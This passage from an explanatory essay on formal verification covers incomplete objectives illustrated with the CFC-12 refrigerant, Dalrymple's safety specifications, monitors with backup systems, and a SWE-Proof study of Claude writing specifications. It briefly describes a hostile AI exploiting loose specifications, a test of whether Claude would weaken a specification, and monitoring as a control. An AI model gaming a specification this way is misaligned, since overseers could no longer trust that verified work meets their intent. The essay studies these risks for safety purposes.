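
The example fits the theorem if the attributes are ln a, ln b and ln c, which have no lower limit. Each is at most ln 12, so if their sum is at least u, each is at least u − 2 ln 12. The third condition therefore holds.

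Changing the example shows why the conditions matter. If a law required c to be at least 1, the robot would stop at a = b = 5.5, and the person would still have a utility of 3.41. If the person's utility were a + b + c, it would be 12 for every division, so leaving c out of the goal would not reduce it. If a and b didn't use resources that c needs, the robot would have no reason to reduce c.

### Meeting requirements instead of maximizing a score

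Proving that an artifact meets its specification doesn't require maximizing anything. Suppose the specification requires a and b each to be at least 3. The equal division passes, and the AI gains nothing by taking more from c, so the theorem no longer applies. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a safety specification must be possible to satisfy completely, which removes the pressure to optimize further.

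But the division with c = 0.01 also passes, so the result depends on how the AI chooses among acceptable designs. If every acceptable division were equally likely, c would be below 1 about 31% of the time and below 0.1 about 3% of the time. A hostile AI could choose a tiny c every time, just as an untrusted prover can exploit a loose formal statement.

Customers can also reintroduce the pressure to optimize. A customer who asks for the cheapest design that meets the specification is asking the AI to maximize savings, and the AI can sacrifice any unlisted property to cut costs. Very demanding requirements have a similar effect. If a and b must each be at least 5.9, then c can't be more than 0.2 and the person's utility can't be more than 1.94, even if the AI tries to help.

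Midgley's team had ordinary requirements that favoured stable substances, and stability was part of what made CFC-12 dangerous. The gas harmed the ozone layer without competing with it for resources, and the team did not need to push any property to an extreme. Giving up maximization therefore removes the theorem's guarantee of a bad result, but it doesn't make an incomplete list safe.

### Permitted effects and definitions of harm

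A specification can list permitted effects and exclude everything else, instead of listing forbidden ones. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" rules of this kind, which are stricter than safety requires, such as a rule that an AI must have no incentive to influence the outside world. A rule for a refrigerant might allow it to carry heat around a sealed circuit but never to leave the circuit.

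A rule like this would have protected the ozone layer without mentioning ozone, but only if the gas had stayed inside. In practice, refrigerators leaked, owners scrapped them, and manufacturers also used CFCs in spray cans. The rule therefore relies on a correct model of how people will use and dispose of the product. It also relies on the permitted effects being harmless. A program allowed to send ordinary database queries, for instance, might trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's server.

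A more ambitious remedy is to define harm itself instead of listing its forms. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a definition that uses a causal model, a set of equations showing how some variables determine others. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

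Suppose the default utility is 0.8. In a model from 1930, choosing CFC-12 leads to a safe kitchen with a utility of 0.9, so the choice causes no harm. In a model that includes the ozone layer, the same choice might lead to a utility of 0.3, while another refrigerant would have given 0.85. The choice now counts as harm under the same definition. But if the modeller took the poisonous refrigerators of the 1920s as normal and set the default at 0.2, the choice would not count as harm even in the second model.

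The definition is still useful because it requires the modeller to state the alternatives and the default, and other people can argue about both. Dalrymple and colleagues call it only a starting point and say it would be challenging to apply to a complex model of the world. The definition also depends on the model already including the variables through which the harm occurs.

### Penalties for side effects

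Some researchers would rather discourage an AI from changing the world in any way that its task doesn't require. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare the likely states of the world with and without the AI, and to penalize the AI heavily for large differences. ARIA's current plan includes a related kind of specification, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing.

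In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such a restriction solves the problem if it works perfectly. When the robot has to keep every unmentioned attribute constant, any improvement in a suitably chosen score also benefits the person. In the example with 12 units, if the robot starts from a = 2, b = 6 and c = 4 and has to leave c alone, it moves to the equal division and the utility rises from 3.87 to 4.16. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes.

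Researchers have tried to avoid this difficulty by limiting how much an AI changes the overall state of the world. This requires a measure of how large a change is, and physical size can be misleading. At its peak, CFC-12 made up only about half a billionth of the molecules in the air. A penalty for changing the composition of the atmosphere would have been negligible unless somebody had already known to give chlorine compounds much more weight. A dam or a new railway, on the other hand, makes large changes that people want. A useful penalty therefore requires some knowledge of which changes matter.

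### Familiar designs, probability bounds and staged tests

A customer can also restrict the AI to kinds of designs that people already understand. This works best where the specification can cover everything relevant, as with a device that must refuse every invalid password. For substances and machines, a long record of safe use is good evidence, but only about effects that somebody would have noticed. By 1970, CFC-12 had been in use for four decades and would have counted as well understood. The restriction also rules out many of the new designs people wanted the AI for.

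Probability bounds allow for the possibility that the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case, in which the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps. If a policy provably meets the specification according to the model, it will meet it in reality with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using the AI for shorter periods before a new check, which gives a stronger guarantee.

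The formula doesn't help anybody find ε. Suppose that a proof limits the probability of harm to δ if the model is right, and that the probability of an important omission from the model is ε. Then

> P(harm) ≤ δ + ε

If δ is one in a million and ε is 1%, the guarantee only limits the probability of harm to about 1%. A better proof would hardly change this limit. The estimate of ε has to come from experience, such as how often similar products have caused unexpected harm, and it is especially uncertain for a new kind of product. If the specification omits a harm, the proof doesn't limit the probability of that harm at all.

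Staged testing is the only one of these remedies that can reveal a harm nobody imagined. Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to compare the world model's predictions with what happens, and to hand control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. In a version Ammann describes, the verifier only has to prove, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still recover, rather than that the main system will always be safe. One critic who commented on Ammann's reply supports monitoring but argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless. However, the guarantee depends on the world model, which is a good reason to keep checking the model.

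Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a similar process, in which the person can revise the robot's goal at regular intervals. If the robot can do unlimited damage between reviews, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. If it wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, the person can make steady progress by always including in the goal the attributes that matter most at that moment. In the example, the value of an extra unit of c is 1/c, which rises from 0.25 to 1 as c falls from 4 to 1. The person would notice this and add c to the goal only if they were measuring c.

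Staged tests therefore depend on harm appearing early, in something people are watching, and while they can still stop it. CFC-12 met none of these conditions. A trial with ten thousand refrigerators would have had no measurable effect on the ozone layer, and the first warning came more than 40 years after the gas was introduced. Since CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about a century, much of the gas already released was still there after production stopped, and no backup system could have removed it.

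A small trial could have shown how slowly CFC-12 breaks down. A rule that any substance released in large quantities must decompose within a few weeks would have excluded it in 1930, when nobody knew what it did to ozone. The rule limits how much of a substance can build up before people discover what it does. It still assumes that the products of decomposition are harmless, and that a few weeks is too short for the substance to do lasting damage.

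## Is writing the specification the real bottleneck?

Several researchers expect AI to make the specification, and not the proof, the hard part of getting reliable answers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Checking a formal proof takes computing time but no human judgement.
2. AI systems are making proofs cheap to find.
3. A proof is useful only if the formal statement expresses what somebody wants.
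4. A correct statement of what people want is therefore the part that remains scarce.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, uses seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, to show how much work proofs used to take. In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Kleppmann notes that for most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would. If AI writes both the program and the proof, a person has to supply only the specification, an arrangement that Max Tegmark calls "vericoding" in *Provably Safe AI*.

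### What the advocates disagree about

Kleppmann thinks specifications will become the main challenge, but a much smaller one than proofs were. Writing a specification takes expertise and careful thought, but it is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. Kleppmann considers the risk of mistranslation manageable and expects culture to be the limiting factor, because engineers will take time to realize that formal methods have become practical.

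Leonardo de Moura agrees that specification will become the core of engineering, but *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) uses the word "bottleneck" for the proof assistant and its library, which determine how much feedback and prior knowledge an AI system can draw on. De Moura also suggests a shortcut for writing specifications, in which a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification for a fast one. For example, a person could approve a simple sorting program, then ask an AI for a faster one and a proof that the two always give the same result.

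Mike Dodds is more pessimistic in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (July 2025). He argues that verifying a system is "merely expensive" once engineers have a good specification. Engineers know what a correct compiler does, for instance, and have already verified one. But nobody has a formal specification of a web browser, and Dodds doubts that anyone could write a coherent one.

Dodds's main example is the PDF format. Users blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty documents, each slightly differently. In one large collection, most documents were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years formalizing the format, but the resulting specification doesn't describe what existing readers do or settle what they should do. Dodds predicts that if proofs become easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and operating-system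 kernel and then get stuck, because "even Claude can't tell us what to want".

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) focuses more on how to tell whether a specification is right. Suppose a user asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that appeared twice, and only the user can say which. Expert review is not enough. Reviewers had rated as "strong" a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the output to be in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty output would also satisfy it.

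Lahiri proposes asking users about examples instead of formulas. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user pick the correct output. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. A few examples can rule out the most likely misunderstandings, though they can't settle every case.

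Miranda thinks deciding what to ask is the one part that people may never be able to hand over to AI, but still considers it manageable and even suggests that a rich enough formal language could express love. Dodds would presumably object that a richer language doesn't help people who haven't decided what they want. When Galois asks whether a specification should allow some unusual behaviour, clients often reply that they haven't thought about it.

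### Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 bug reports

The most direct test of the argument is SWE-Proof, from September 2026. It has 500 bug reports, each with a formal specification. Ma and colleagues used these same reports to test whether Claude would weaken a specification. In one report, a user of a plotting library complains that part of a histogram is cut off. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point, and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, an enormous box around a tiny plot would also meet the specification.

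AI agents wrote these specifications with access to the correct repairs and the tests that the repairs had to pass. Other agents then tried to find correct programs that a specification would reject and faulty ones that it would accept. Finally, Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help and ran the tests, which it could not see, on its repairs:

| What Claude received | Passed the hidden tests |
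|---|---|
| Bug report only | 85.0% |
| Verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| Location of the repair | 88.2% |
| Verifier and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |
| The correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The figures for formal specifications are averages over three verification systems, including Lean. Giving Claude a correct formal specification eliminated about two thirds of the failures, but having Claude write its own did not improve results. Some of the benefit came from learning which functions to change, but results were still 6.9 percentage points better with the specification than with that information alone.

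The English specification did even better on the tests, so this gain came from knowing what the repair should do, not from the formal language. The agents that wrote the supplied specifications had seen the correct repairs, whereas Claude had to infer the requirements from the bug report and the code. This supports the claim that good requirements are scarce, but it doesn't show that translating them into a formal language is the hard part.

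The formal specification helped with errors that the tests missed. AI auditors searched for inputs on which Claude's repairs behaved differently from the correct ones. Of the 425 repairs that had passed the tests with no help, 134 (32%) failed this audit. Ma and colleagues describe the proportion as about a quarter, which is the share of all 500. With the English specification, the audit lowered the pass rate from 97.8% to 80.0%. With the formal specification, the rate fell only from 95.1% to 94.2% when Claude also had to prove that its implementation met the specification. However, a proof cannot expose a mistake in the specification itself.

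### Why Claude's own specifications failed

Ma and colleagues also tested specification writing separately. Claude received a bug report and the project's code, and had to write a specification and a program that provably met it. Three AI auditors then tried to find faults by running other programs through the verifier and comparing Claude's assumptions about existing functions with what those functions really do. A specification passed if a majority of the auditors accepted it on all five of these points:

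- It excludes no input that the repaired code should handle.
- A correct program can meet it.
- No faulty program can meet it.
- Its assumptions about existing code are true.
- It covers all the behaviour that the bug report requires.

On average, 56% of the specifications passed, ranging from 46.0% with a verifier for Python to 61.4% with Lean. The most common fault was incomplete coverage, which affected 42.5% of them. About 13% would have rejected a correct program, and each of the other faults affected less than 4%. A typical failed specification described some functions correctly but omitted others that the repair also had to change. Ma and colleagues call this a failure of "faithfulness", by which they mean covering the whole task.

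Another result suggests that Claude's main difficulty was knowing what to cover. In three settings, Claude had to pass the hidden tests, prove that its implementation met a specification, and convince auditors that its repair matched the implementation. It succeeded on 84.7% of the bug reports with its own specification, 94.2% with a correct one, and 91.1% when it wrote its own but knew which functions to change, so this knowledge closed about two thirds of the gap. When Claude knew which functions to change but didn't write a specification, it succeeded on 88.2%, even though the requirements were less strict. Writing a specification may therefore help a model that already knows what the specification has to cover.

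When Claude wrote both the repair and the specification, 92.3% of the specifications failed the audit if the repair was unsuccessful, compared with 50.5% if it was successful. A difficult bug could cause both failures, so this doesn't show that one led to the other. About half of the successful repairs came with a faulty specification, so Claude could often fix a bug without being able to specify the result correctly.

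The study covers a single model, and companies have since released stronger ones. The auditors were also AI systems, and Ma and colleagues describe their verdicts as evidence, not proof. Most of the repairs were small, with an average of two functions and 14 lines. In a second collection, of larger tasks, Ma and colleagues could not produce specifications for 22 of 266. Most of those 22 repairs only renamed or moved code, which a specification of inputs and outputs cannot express.

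### Short statements and shared specifications

The argument that writing the specification is the real bottleneck is weakest where a short statement has a long proof, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard says in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* that an expert can usually tell easily whether a Lean statement matches the theorem in a paper. The exceptions are statements such as the Hodge conjecture, which need definitions that Mathlib lacks. The newer models' results on textbook statements suggest that formalizers are improving too.

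Some software specifications are also short. Early in 2026, an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The requirement fits in one sentence, but the proof took 32,000 lines, according to AI Engineer (2026).

Even this requirement leaves things out. The theorem covers only inputs smaller than one gibibyte, a limit that de Moura says the AI chose to make the proof work. A program that "compressed" data by leaving it unchanged would also satisfy the one-sentence requirement. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes later tested a verified Lean version of zlib and found two bugs that the compression theorem doesn't cover, one in the code that reads archives and one in the software that runs Lean programs.

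People can also share specifications. Once experts have specified a common component, anyone who writes a new version can reuse their specification. De Moura hopes that engineers will rebuild cryptography, databases and compilers from components proved against shared specifications, so that the components are certain to fit together. Many users would then share the effort of careful review.

It would also spread any mistake that the reviewers missed. Symbolic Software (2026) reports one in a formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys. One step requires dividing by 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. The usual method is to add half the divisor before dividing, so for d = 4 the number to add is 8. The specification added 1664 for every value of d. The error was there from the first version in August 2024, and a program fully proved to match this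 specification would have computed the wrong function. Symbolic Software is in a dispute with the specification's developers, but it identifies the line and the correction, so anyone can check them against the standard.

### The cost of large proofs

Some proofs take a lot of computing power to check. Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on an ordinary machine, but it quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a computer with 500 gigabytes. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) mentions a project of more than 50 million lines on another theorem, and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. He says the current method of rechecking proofs with separate programs will not work at that scale.

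Checking speed depends on the checker as well as the proof. A new checker that comes with Lean can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. Finding a proof takes additional computing time.

### Bugs in Lean's kernel

The argument also assumes that the checker is right. In the summer of 2026, researchers using AI systems found several bugs that could make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July.

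Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof only because of another bug in the kernel. As de Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July, and the developers produced a fix an hour later. According to the Lean Language Reference, the bug could also defeat comparator.

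A second, separately written checker is useful but can fail along with the first. The false disproof had passed a week-old version of one such checker, nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's newest version no longer had. Paulson (2026) questioned the value of such checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knowing of no case where one had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records a further false proof that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted.

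In October, Lean's developers added four more checkers to the standard download, along with a command that runs a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. Claude also proved that con-leche can never accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Compiler bugs could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to write a second version in another programming language and proved that it follows the same method. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

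DeMillo and Lipton treat the checker bugs as evidence that formal proof only moves the need for trust into software. But one repair to a checker helps everyone who installs it, whereas people have to find misformalizations one statement at a time. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bugs in de Moura's postmortem, and Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. Formalizers, however, often write unfaithful statements by accident.

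### Four meanings of "bottleneck"

Whether writing the specification is the bottleneck depends on what "bottleneck" means. It can mean the work that takes people the most time, the work that takes the most computation, the most likely source of error, or the work that people cannot delegate.

| Is the specification the bottleneck for… | Mathematics | Software | Physical designs |
|---|---|---|---|
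| Human labour? | Yes, if a library lacks the definitions | Increasingly | Probably not |
| Computing cost? | No | No | No |
| Errors? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| What people must do themselves? | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with research |

Recent experience in mathematics supports the claim that writing the specification is the bottleneck, at least in terms of labour. Experts spent ten months writing the statements in AnnalsChallenge, and Axiom's AI system proved most of them within a few months of their release. But the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needed only one line, so the claim doesn't hold for every theorem.

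In software, Claude could usually write the proofs that SWE-Proof required, so the main work left for people is writing specifications. That is a large change from the 20 person-years spent on proving seL4 correct, though it may not yet extend to whole systems. A complete specification for a browser might take so much work that nobody would try to write one.

The designers of a new molecule or machine have little experience with proofs. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that drones and DNA synthesis machines have no proofs of safety, although such proofs would be very valuable. Dickson infers that they are impractical. Proofs were still hard to produce when Dickson wrote this in 2024, so their absence alone doesn't show whether the obstacle was writing the specification or proving that a design meets it. But even if proofs were easy to produce, a designer would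 still need to learn how a substance behaves in the body or the atmosphere, which can take years of experiments.

Writing the specification is not the computing bottleneck, because a formal statement usually takes far less computing to write and compile than its proof takes to find and check. For physical designs, detailed simulation can take much more computing than either.

The evidence that specifications are the main source of errors is strongest in mathematics, where researchers regularly find unfaithful statements but rarely find a kernel that accepts a false theorem. In software, the code and hardware around the proved program are another major source of errors, and Fonseca and colleagues found far more bugs in connecting code than in specifications. But SWE-Proof shows that specifications can be much less reliable when an AI writes them from a vague request. For physical designs,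 a false assumption about the world can be as dangerous as a missing requirement, as the aircraft accident in Warsaw showed.

Even if an AI writes all the formal text, people still have to decide what they want. A mathematician has to choose the question, and only the user can say which duplicates a program should remove. Some of these decisions affect many people. De Moura notes that a specification for a medical device or a voting system encodes values, and that making it formal and public lets people examine that choice, though they still have to make it themselves. Deciding doesn't always require reading formal code, since developers using TiCoder could show what they wanted by judging a few examples.

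People may know what they want from a physical design and still be unable to specify it, as happened with the refrigerant CFC-12 before chemists discovered its effect on ozone.
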